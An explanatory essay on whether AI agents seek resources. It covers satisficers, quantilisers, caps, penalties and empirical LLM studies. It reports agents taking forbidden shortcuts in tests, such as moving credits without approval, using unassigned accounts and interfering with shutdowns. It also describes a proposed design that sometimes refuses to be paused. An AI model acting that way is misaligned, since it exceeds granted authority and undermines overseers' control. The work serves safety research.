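Bostrom had already made the argument in a 2012 footnote about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. The agent can use extra resources to test whether all 32 meet the specifications, correct any faults, and test them again. Bostrom added the condition that no other action available to the agent has a higher expected utility.

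Suppose that reaching the target is worth 1, and that the agent initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has failed. Each check divides that chance by ten, because the agent repairs any fault it finds.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Second | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| Third | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

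If there is no penalty for checking, the agent never stops, even though all possible checks together are worth at most 0.001. If each check carries a penalty of 0.0001, the first is worth nine times the penalty and the second is worth slightly less than the penalty, so the agent stops after one.

Even a tiny penalty for each check makes the agent stop fairly soon. With a penalty of one trillionth per check, it makes nine checks instead of one. But nine checks could still use a lot of resources. If the first check needs one computer and each later check needs ten times as many as the one before, the ninth needs 100 million. The agent might still lose very little by taking those computers from other people.

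The assumption that every check divides the doubt by ten is optimistic, because an agent with a faulty memory might misremember the checks too. If 0.0004 of the original doubt comes from a fault that affects every check, repeating them can remove at most the other 0.0006. The agent would then do better to build new instruments that don't share the fault, which also takes resources.

### What would make a check costly?

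An agent that wants only a million paperclips has no other use for its machines and electricity once the paperclips are made, so it gives up nothing by using them to recount. Their only remaining value to the agent is whatever the next check would gain. A paperclip maximiser would seldom recount its first million, because it could use the same machines to make more. The modest goal removes this competing use, which would otherwise have ended the checking.

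*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* suggests that people stop checking whether they have met a goal because more checking would interfere with their other aims. Having several aims is not enough to stop the checking, though, if the agent can meet them all. In the post's example, an AI that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch gets all three, but might still use the Earth's resources to improve its chances of spotting a fake.

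Delay gives an agent a reason not to gather resources, but only until its goal appears to be met. Gallow's agent Sia would only delay her milk delivery by gathering resources first. The post's objection is that she might turn the Earth into computers afterwards to confirm that she had really fetched the milk. If she had hallucinated the first delivery, a late one would still be better than none.

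It proposes adding a deadline, such as delivering the milk within the next ten minutes. Once the ten minutes are over, Sia has either succeeded or failed, and nothing she does can change that. She may still be very unsure whether she delivered the milk, but she can't gain anything by acting on that doubt.

A deadline doesn't restrain the agent until the deadline arrives, so a target for the end of the decade leaves a lot of time for checking. The agent may also doubt its clock. If Sia thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the ten minutes aren't up, a check that would have gained 0.0009 is now worth about a trillionth. She will still make it if it has no downside, but almost any downside would stop her.

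Checking can also put the goal at risk. The post considers an AI that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the Earth to recount this year's batch might set off a geological disaster, anger an omnipotent Creator or provoke people to resist. The post argues that each of these is more likely than the count still being wrong after thousands of recounts, and any of them could disrupt next year's production.

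Suppose taking over the Earth would let the AI do another recount, worth a billionth of a year's utility, but has a one in 10,000 chance of stopping production for ten years. The expected loss is a thousandth of a year's utility, a million times the gain, so the AI leaves the Earth alone.

This works as long as people are the main danger to an AI that attacks them and no danger to one that leaves them alone. If the AI thought there was a 1 per cent chance each year that people would close its factory, it would have a reason to stop them unrelated to counting. A yearly target makes that reason stronger, because the AI could lose every future year's production.

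### Could the doubt be exactly zero?

An agent that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability can never come to believe something it has given a probability of zero, whatever evidence it sees. If it were completely certain that it had its paperclips and then found the warehouse empty, it would have to conclude that they were there anyway. Its designers therefore have good reason to leave it some doubt.

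Rounding might remove the doubt by accident. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. After 14 checks, the agent's doubt is 10⁻¹⁷, and a program that stores the probability of success will round that probability to exactly 1. A fifteenth check can't raise it further. A program that stores the doubt itself can make about 300 more checks before that number rounds to zero. Whether the agent stops would therefore depend on which number a programmer chose to store. A system that could rewrite itself might treat the rounding as a flaw and repair it.

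A designer could also define the target as a counter that reads one million, so that doubts about the paperclips wouldn't matter. But the agent could then set the counter to one million without making any paperclips. It might also doubt its reading of the counter or worry that somebody would reset it.

### Guarding a million paperclips

The worry about the counter is a reason to acquire resources even when the agent has no doubt about the present. Suppose an AI wants a million paperclips to exist a hundred years from now. It has made them, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fire, a thief or a government will destroy them, so they have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

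If the AI can halve the yearly risk, the chance rises to 61 per cent. Halving the risk again raises the chance to 78 per cent, and a third halving raises it to 88 per cent. The third improvement is the smallest, but it is still worth more than a hundred times as much as the first check in the earlier example. Guarding can therefore be a much stronger reason to acquire resources than residual doubt.

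Bostrom noted that humans might be threats to such an agent as well as physical resources it could use. An AI that had a million paperclips and no use for anyone's metal might still have reason to keep people away from the warehouse. It wouldn't necessarily attack them, since an attack could provoke the danger it was trying to prevent. A weak AI might do better to bury the paperclips in a remote place.

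The wording of the goal matters. An AI that wants to have made a million paperclips by midnight has no reason to guard them the next morning, while one that wants a million paperclips to exist has to protect them for as long as its goal applies.

### A sure tenth or a one-in-five chance of everything

Even if a goal doesn't end an agent's drive to acquire resources, it can change what the agent will risk to get more. Suppose people offer an AI a guaranteed 10 per cent of all resources. If it refuses, it can try to seize everything, but it has only a 20 per cent chance of success and gets nothing if it fails.

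An AI might have to choose between a guaranteed 10% of all resources and an attempt to take everything, which has a 20% chance of success and leaves it with nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear, equal to its share of resources, the guaranteed share is worth 0.1 and the attempt is worth 0.2, so it makes the attempt. If its utility is instead the square root of its share, the guaranteed share is worth √0.1, or about 0.316, while the attempt is still worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2, so it takes the guaranteed share.

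Both AIs maximise expected utility, and both prefer more resources to fewer. But the second AI gets almost a third of the utility it could get from all resources from the first tenth of them. An agent with diminishing marginal utility always prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, which economists call risk aversion.

The square root is still a fairly greedy utility function. The table gives the smallest guaranteed share that each of three AIs would accept instead of trying to seize everything. The formula in the last column has an upper limit of 1, and a small share is enough to bring the AI close to it.

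| Chance of seizing everything | Linear, *s* | Square root, √*s* | Low ceiling, 1 − e^(−50*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 9.2% |

Any diminishing marginal utility makes a weak AI much easier to satisfy. When the AI is strong, a utility that grows with the square root of resources hardly helps, and people would have to hand over 81 per cent of everything to satisfy an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning. If its utility had a low ceiling, less than 5 per cent would be enough.

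A ceiling on utility also limits the risk an agent will take for a large prize. If the earlier agent with utility R/(1+R) holds 99 units, its utility is 0.99 and can never exceed 1, so it will refuse any gamble with more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, however large the prize. The agent with utility ln(1+R) has no ceiling, so with the same 99 units it will stake everything on a coin toss if winning would leave it with more than 9,999.

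### What a small share of a large future could buy

Many human wishes seem to be satiable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argued that most people have quickly diminishing marginal utility in wealth, and plausibly in power too. For example, most people would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of power over none, even though the average number of lives is the same.

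They also argued that superintelligent AI could make the world so rich that a small part of its output would satisfy many such wishes almost completely. Giving everyone $40,000 a year would use only 5 per cent of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings.

This makes a bargain possible between people whose wishes can be fully met and agents whose wishes cannot. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compared three ways of dividing the future between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would benefit far more than humans from the same resources. Either group could get everything, or the digital minds could get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

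Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would find the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Bostrom and Shulman thought that from an ordinary human point of view, it might also be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything. They therefore found it attractive to make the split more likely and both extremes less likely.

A contest in which each side has an even chance of getting everything is worth 0.5 to each, while the split is worth 0.9999 to one and about 0.9 to the other. If both sides had linear utility, an equal split would also be worth 0.5 to each, no better than the contest unless fighting used up resources. The bargain is so good because one side needs so little, and it would work equally well with the roles reversed. An AI with a satiable goal could take the 0.01 per cent and leave people the rest, which is one reason Shulman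 had suggested building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy.

But a wish that can be fully met today may not stay that way. *Questions about and Objections to*, an online post on Bostrom and Shulman's work on digital minds, criticizes them for not explaining why a tiny share would be nearly as good for humans as everything. It also notes that Bostrom had once suggested that people might invent new ways of reaching very high well-being that use a great deal of resources, so a share that seems lavish today could come to seem small. Bostrom said only that this might happen, and he and Shulman also made their claim tentatively.

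### Training a model to prefer the sure share

Designers who can't be sure of giving an AI the right goals might try to make it risk-averse as a backup safeguard. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a constitution, a document that describes the character a model should have, and included what economists call constant absolute risk aversion towards the model's own resources.

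The standard formula for this attitude gives *x* units of resources a utility of:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax)

A higher *a* makes the agent more cautious. The utility has a ceiling of 1. The low ceiling in the table of guaranteed shares uses the same formula with *a* set to 50. The word "constant" means that the agent makes the same decision about a given bet however much it already owns.

When the stakes are small, an agent with this formula chooses much as one with linear utility would. Suppose *a* is one thousandth and *x* is in dollars. The agent prefers a 20 per cent chance of 10 dollars to a sure dollar. But it prefers a sure 1,000 dollars, which has a utility of 0.63, to a 20 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars, which has an expected utility of just under 0.2. An AI like this could take sensible small risks in its daily work and still prefer a deal with people to a rebellion.

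Dhoot and colleagues trained the models by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and is trained to write more like a teacher model. They then tested the models on a benchmark of risky choices. The character-trained models were competitive with models trained directly on the benchmark, even though they had never seen its format. On two of the four models tested, character training also carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of choices. The choice of model and the amount of training text mattered more than changes to the constitution.

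The results show that a description of a character can change how a model chooses between gambles, including in formats it hasn't practised, but a benchmark can't establish what the model would do with a real chance to seize resources. Training that failed to give an AI the goals its designers intended may also have failed to give it the intended attitude to risk. The defence is useful only if caution is easier to instil than good goals, which is uncertain because caution carried over better on only half the models.

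Even real caution doesn't always favour people, because a cautious AI may also doubt that they will keep their promise. The AI with square-root utility will accept the offer of a tenth only if it thinks the chance of receiving it is above 63 per cent.

### One modest goal and one endless one

An AI may have one goal that can be fully met and another that can't. Suppose the first goal takes 100 units of resources to reach, and each unit used for it adds 1 to the AI's utility. Each unit the AI turns into paperclips adds only 0.001, however many paperclips it already has.

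The AI will use its first 100 units for the target, because a unit there is worth a thousand times as much. After that, more units don't help meet the target, but each one still adds 0.001. If acquiring a unit subtracts less than that, the AI will keep acquiring them without limit, just as a pure paperclip maximiser would. Giving paperclips a smaller weight lowers this threshold, but as long as the weight is above zero and acquiring resources subtracts nothing, the AI never stops.

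The AI's designers might not notice until late that it could start acquiring resources again. While each unit costs 0.01, the AI stops at 100 units and looks as if it will acquire no more. If a new technology then cuts the cost to 0.0001, it resumes acquiring, even though its goals haven't changed.

A small weight can also do good. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a planner who cares mainly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, the planner allows factory farming. As society grows richer, cheap meat matters less, and the planner eventually bans factory farming. With enough wealth, how much the planner cares about animals hardly matters, provided it isn't zero.

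Likewise, a person whose own desires are easily met may still want more resources to help others. In a comment on the online essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one writer expected their selfish desires to "get saturated almost immediately", which would leave the rest of the universe's resources for the welfare of other minds.

Whether the endless part of a mixture is dangerous depends on what else the agent values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses the term "rapid swamping" for an AI that could value success at some goal enough to outweigh the loss of human control. Suppose the AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 5. A target worth at most 1 can never outweigh that loss, but paperclips worth 0.001 each will if disempowering humanity would yield more than 5,000 of them. According to the paper, training probably wouldn't produce an AI with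 such extreme priorities.

The weights also determine how a mixed agent bargains. Suppose an AI gets 0.9 from meeting a target that requires a tenth of all resources, and up to 0.1 more in proportion to its total share. A guaranteed tenth is worth 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, so the AI will accept it unless its chance of seizing everything is above 91 per cent. With the two weights swapped, the guaranteed tenth is worth only 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the AI will prefer a one-in-five chance of seizing everything. Both AIs would collect unclaimed resources forever if they could do so without giving anything up, but at one-in-five odds only the second would fight people for theirs.

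## Does an agent that stops at good enough, or works under limits, escape?

A maximising AI will collect unclaimed resources for as long as they help it achieve its goal. Its designers could keep an endless goal but change how the AI chooses, so that it accepts good-enough results. Or they could keep the maximiser and limit its time, resources or effects on the world.

### Between 5 computers and 34

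In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described a way of choosing that he called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. In AI safety, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold.

The chess robot that gave up 5 wins for each unit of computing power was a maximiser. It bought 13 units and expected about 864 wins after subtracting those it gave up. If it were instead a satisficer that accepted any plan worth at least 800 wins, it could buy anywhere from 5 to 34 units. If it could steal units by giving up 0.1 wins for each, it could take anywhere from 5 to 1,994, while a maximiser would steal only 99.

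The argument for the acquisition drive assumes that the agent takes the best action, so it fails for a satisficer. But the threshold gives the robot no reason for restraint either. Its behaviour depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the definition does not specify. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, it may well buy five units. If it picks a number of units to steal at random from the acceptable range, it will steal more than the maximiser about 95 per cent of the time.

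The threshold also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds that a simple learning program's exploration does not settle when its aspiration level is too high. If the chess robot had to buy its computing power and wanted 870 wins, no plan would meet its threshold, and it might keep searching indefinitely.

One remedy is to specify how the agent should choose among acceptable plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected result within an acceptable set, then uses performance and safety criteria to choose from that set. With an added rule to use as few resources as possible, the chess robot would take five units. The restraint would come from this added rule, so the designers would have to define resource use correctly.

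Some systems satisfice on some criteria but still optimise another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that optimises a language model's answers for a primary criterion while making them meet thresholds on several others. If more resources helped such an agent with its primary objective, it would have the same reason to acquire them as any maximiser, as long as it stayed within the thresholds.

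### A satisficer that rewrites itself

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to modify itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold. It can turn itself into a maximiser. Writing U for the number of paperclips and E for its expected value, he compared two situations:

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So if a satisficer has a strategy that passes its threshold, a maximiser that takes over the strategy will do at least as well. When the strategy is complicated and the satisficer's program is simple to rewrite, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to pass the threshold. Armstrong noted an exception when other agents punish maximisers.

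A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse them, which would raise her expectation to 9, so she rewrites herself. Another commenter replied that if she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, she can plan to refuse the nine and so act like a maximiser without becoming one.

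Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, but his inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan. A satisficer that already has another acceptable plan is indifferent between the two. Sally's case is different because no other option passes her threshold. A satisficer with an easy task may never consider rewriting itself, and how likely it is to consider it depends on how it searches for plans.

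A satisficer could also build a helper, a separate program that gathers resources and makes as many paperclips as possible. The satisficer's goal is met once nine paperclips are likely enough, but the helper keeps running unsupervised. The satisficer has no reason to prefer this plan, but it also has no reason to avoid it or to give the helper an off switch.

A threshold on expected utility also lets through long shots. A plan with a one in a thousand chance of making 10,000 paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it passes a threshold of nine even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would reject that plan, but it is still a maximiser, with nine paperclips as its target.

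### Choosing at random from the top one per cent

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a more precise way to avoid extreme plans. Her agent, a quantiliser, starts with a set of actions that its designers trust, such as those a person might take, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

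Let γ(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted set, and P(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action in the top fraction therefore has probability γ(a)/q, and a discarded one has probability zero. An action on the boundary falls somewhere between. For every action:

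P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) h(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of choosing from the trusted set without any ranking. If *q* is 0.01, the factor is 100. If one action in a million in the trusted set seizes other people's resources, the quantiliser will seize them at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, however much utility doing so would gain.

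The designers don't need to know h, so the bound covers harms they forgot to include in the utility function. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, gave the intuition that a teacher may leave some failures out of the goal, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. For example, a person who never thought to forbid bank robbery still very rarely robs banks.

The bound allows much ordinary acquisition. Suppose 1 per cent of the plans in the trusted set involve renting more computers, and these plans win the most games. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.01 will then rent computers every time. It acts like a maximiser when the options are things people do fairly often, and avoids only what they hardly ever do.

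The protection therefore comes from the trusted set rather than the random choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes quantilisers in its analysis of which decision rules tend to seek power, and gives every option the same base probability. The robot at the junction has one room on the left and three on the right, with randomly drawn rewards. If all four rooms are equally likely in the trusted set, a quantiliser goes right three times in four, like a maximiser. If people go right only once in a thousand times, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 goes right at most once in a hundred.

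### What a quantiliser gives up

Suppose the plans people would suggest to the chess robot are worth between 400 and 600 wins, with every value equally likely, except that one plan in a million is to take over other people's computers, which is worth 900 wins.

| Fraction *q* | Average wins | Chance of taking over the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 590 | 1 in 100,000 |
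| 0.01 | 599 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 603 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 900 | Certain |

With q at 0.01, the robot has nearly all the wins that ordinary plans can provide, and any further improvement comes from the takeover. Stopping there would forgo just as much if the rare plan were a harmless invention. A quantiliser doesn't distinguish a brilliant idea from a terrible one if people would come up with both equally rarely. According to MIRI, though, no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. When no action may have a probability above γ(a)/q, the agent maximises expected utility by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

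The guarantee applies to a single decision. A robot that makes one decision a minute makes about 10,000 in a week. If each carries a one in 10,000 chance of a seizure, the chance of at least one seizure that week is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for someone who chose from the trusted set without ranking it. The guarantee weakens further when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. If quantilising makes each of two choices 100 times as likely, it can make the harmful pair 10,000 times as likely. The robot could avoid this by quantilising a whole week's plan in one draw, but it would need a trusted set of week-long plans.

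MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If one ordinary action in a hundred does serious harm, a quantiliser that can make harm up to 100 times as likely offers no protection.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers. MIRI answers a similar worry by arguing that a quantiliser will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre by the standards of the trusted distribution. That condition may not hold for a quantiliser that writes software, since programmers routinely build systems that optimise something.

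*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related result for agents with unreliable rewards. Some states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is higher than their true reward, and an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may end up in one of them. The proposed agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at or above a cut-off. If one state in 10,000 is corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the paper's formula gives a best cut-off of 0.99. The agent's average loss is close to zero when a small enough fraction of states are corrupt.

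Language models already use something like quantilising. In best-of-n, a model writes *n* answers and a second program picks the one with the highest score. With 100 answers, the chance that any given kind of bad answer wins is at most 100 times its normal rate, the same limit as for a quantiliser with *q* at 0.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that selecting too strongly for the score can make the answers worse, and that tuning the strength of selection with an algorithm reduces the problem. Those experiments measured the quality of answers and did not test whether an agent acquires resources.

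### The pressure behind a cap

The shadow price makes precise Omohundro's remark that systems with built-in limits on resource use would always be under pressure to get more. Suppose the chess robot is limited to five units of computing power, which give it 833 expected wins. A sixth unit would add about 24 wins, so the robot would give up to about 24 wins to get round the limit and obtain that unit.

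That applies to a limit imposed from outside, such as a lock on the computer room door. But if the utility function itself counts only games won with five units or fewer, a sixth unit has no value to the robot, so it has no reason to acquire one. Omohundro's remark is then too strong, as long as the function measures everything the designers meant to limit.

A cap also strengthens the efficiency drive. A program that doubles the work each unit does raises the robot's expected wins by 76 when the robot has five units, but by only half a win when it has 999.

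Resource use is hard to measure because the robot can use resources through others. If the cap covers only machines the robot owns, the robot can rent more. If the cap also covers spending, the robot can persuade another program to analyse openings on a thousand computers as a favour. Counting every resource that anyone uses because of the robot's actions would close this gap, but it would also count the electricity used by everyone who watches the robot's games online.

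*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a defense against attacks that trick language-model agents into wasting resources. The defense estimates from normal runs how much each stage of a task should use, and a gateway outside the agent enforces that budget. The cap holds whatever the agent's goals are, as long as the agent can't get past the gateway, but any computing that another system does for the agent would also have to go through a gateway.

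Telling an agent that resources are limited is a weaker measure. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models ran physics simulations after being told explicitly that every attempt added to the total computing used. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that in some cases a model had a good enough result early but kept searching for the optimal one, and in others it chose a far finer resolution than the task needed. Some models also stopped before finding a more efficient solution, so the evidence points to poor judgement about when to stop rather than a general tendency to use more computing.

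### Thirty days to grow

A deadline limits an agent in a different way, because resources that arrive too late are useless. Time is easier to measure than resource use, but a deadline restrains the agent much less if its resources grow quickly.

Suppose that each day a factory can either double its number of machines or make one paperclip per machine. With a deadline in three days, it makes the most paperclips by growing for one or two days, to two or four times its original size. With thirty days, it should grow for 28 or 29 days, to at least 268 million times its original size.

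A deadline in an agent's goal doesn't automatically apply to other agents it builds. The factory might build helpers that go on gathering metal after the thirty days are over. Nothing that happens after the deadline affects the factory's utility, so it gains nothing by making them stop. A designer who wants the helpers to stop has to include that in the goal.

### Penalties for changing the world

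Designers can subtract utility for using resources or causing side effects instead of setting a fixed cap. A penalty for resource use has the same measurement problem as a cap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two ways to measure side effects. Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach desirable states. Attainable utility preservation penalises any substantial change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

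Relative reachability does not penalize a robot for picking up an abandoned computer, because the robot loses no options. Attainable utility preservation does penalize it, because the robot could now do better at many things besides chess.

For example, suppose that taking over a town's data centre would raise the robot's attainable score by 40 points for proving theorems, by 60 for earning money and by nothing for tidying the tournament hall. The average change is about 33 points, so if the data centre would bring 100 more wins, the designers must give the average change a weight of more than 3 to deter the robot. But the same weight would also stop the robot from buying a useful chess book that adds two wins and changes the average by one point. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore proposes adjusting the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often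 violations occur.

Whether the penalty covers resources used through another agent depends on who controls that agent. If a helper obeys the robot, the helper's computers increase what the robot can do, so the penalty applies. If the robot builds a helper that takes no orders and works only for the robot's success, the helper can seize the data centre without making the robot any better at proving theorems. The measured change is then close to zero, even though the town has lost its computers.

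*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents that asked for help fell by the same amount. When automatic checks reported errors in the shared code instead, agents could keep helping but choose safer ways to do it. However, broken code is much easier to detect than most of the harm an AI could do by gathering resources.

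### Models told or trained to hold back

Developers can also try to make the model itself more restrained. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added a short text to the end of prompts for the language model Qwen3-30B Instruct and tested for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The model showed such behaviour in 81.69 per cent of cases when the text encouraged it and in 2.82 per cent when the text discouraged it. This compares two opposite instructions, so it doesn't measure how much the discouraging text improves on the model's normal behaviour. Somebody else could also easily reverse a restraint that depends on a few sentences.

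The effects of training might last longer than those of a prompt. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse about their own resources, and in the two Gemma models the caution carried over strongly from money to computing time. When the choice was presented differently from the original test, their best-trained Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original test.

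The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused favourable gambles in every question that tested for this. All four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

Another design gives an AI the goal of increasing people's power and makes it favour better actions without always taking the best one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests that such an agent would manage resources fairly and sustainably. The agent would also protect its own existence and sometimes refuse to let people pause it, when it calculated that continuing would leave people with more power overall.

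## Have AI systems shown either drive?

Whether designers need restraints like these depends partly on what AI systems do without them. When Omohundro made his prediction, researchers had no program they could test it on. Agents built on language models now run code, handle budgets and work for days at a time, so researchers can look for both drives directly.

An agent that gathers resources could have several reasons for doing so. A chess robot might rent more computers because its owner told it to. It might do so because it was rewarded for renting computers in training, and now rents them whether or not they help. Or it might have worked out that more computers would win it more games. Only in this last case is the extra computing power an instrumental goal, which is what Omohundro predicted. These three cases can be called assigned, trained and chosen resource-seeking.

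The robot's behaviour may look the same in all three cases, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing the circumstances. A robot that chooses to rent computers should stop when they no longer help it win games, while one that learned renting as a habit should continue. Language models complicate this because they learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that seize power. A model may act out such a story when a prompt resembles one.

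### Told to, or rewarded for it

When tests of what models can do involve resource-seeking, the models have usually been told to do it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) distinguishes such tests from tests of what models tend to choose. It cites RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute on whether AI agents can copy themselves. According to the paper, work of this kind shows that leading models can acquire resources and deploy computing power when prompts or supporting software direct them to.

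An agent's success at acquiring resources when told to is evidence for premise 4 of Omohundro's argument, which requires that the agent can get resources without sacrificing too much. An agent that couldn't rent a server when told to wouldn't manage it on its own initiative either. But success on an assigned task doesn't show that the agent would attempt it without being told to.

The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened is an example of trained resource-seeking. In language models, the trained behaviour can be much milder. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which concerns unwanted biases that training on human feedback can strengthen, defines "resource acquisition" as an AI collaboratively asking for more information, data or resources to improve the interaction. People who rate answers might well like such requests. Under this definition, a chatbot that asks for a spreadsheet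 would count as acquiring resources, whereas Omohundro's sense of the term extends to a robot robbing a bank. A reported rate of resource acquisition is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

### Sixteen copies of one model

If rewards teach a model to pursue goals, it might show more instrumental behaviour as its training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers. In the last stage, a program checked its answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and rewarded the correct ones.

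Sixteen of these copies were given the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded each written answer from 0 to 1, and answers graded 0.5 or higher counted as instrumental.

| Point in training | Instrumental answers |
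|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reward training | 46.1% |
| 800 steps into reward training | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the increase came before the reward training began, and the reward training ended with the rate at less than half its starting level. A task-by-task comparison supports the overall fall, since thirteen tasks drew an instrumental answer from the first copy but not from the final model, and only three changed in the other direction. The paper's abstract and body give different p-values for the fall, but all are below 0.05. In a preliminary test of a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

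The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to account for the result. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each task by whether its language was openly harmful, whether it served a social good and whether it presented humans as an obstacle. These features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Adjusting for harmful wording did not change the difference between the first and last copies.

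The grading is less reliable. A second language model agreed with GPT-4o's grades on about 69 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55 per cent at the peak. The fall to the final model is therefore more trustworthy than the exact height of the peak.

These results are evidence against the simple view that training by reward steadily makes a model more instrumental. They are only weak evidence about the acquisition drive, because none of the six kinds of task is specifically about money or computing power, and the model only wrote answers without taking actions. The rewards also came from problems with checkable answers. A model solving an equation in one reply can't use a second computer, so this training may never have made gathering resources worthwhile. Alparslan and colleagues similarly suggested that such training may narrow a model towards the reasoning the checker rewards instead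 of creating an open-ended pressure to seek power.

### Seven tasks with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested how agents behave with real tools. They put each agent in an isolated computer environment with files, policies, logs and working programs, and gave it an ordinary job. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt did not mention.

Two of the seven jobs concern resources most directly. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, the agent has to submit a training job for AI chips before a deadline, and can do so through an account with a higher allowance that it wasn't assigned. Other shortcuts include interfering with a scheduled shutdown, overriding a maintenance block or leaving hidden notes for a later session. The researchers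 scored the runs by checking what had changed in the environment rather than relying on the agent's account of its actions.

They ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every job, or 1,680 runs in all. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, which is 5.1 per cent. Each version accounts for 210 runs, and the reported differences between versions give these counts:

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
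|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

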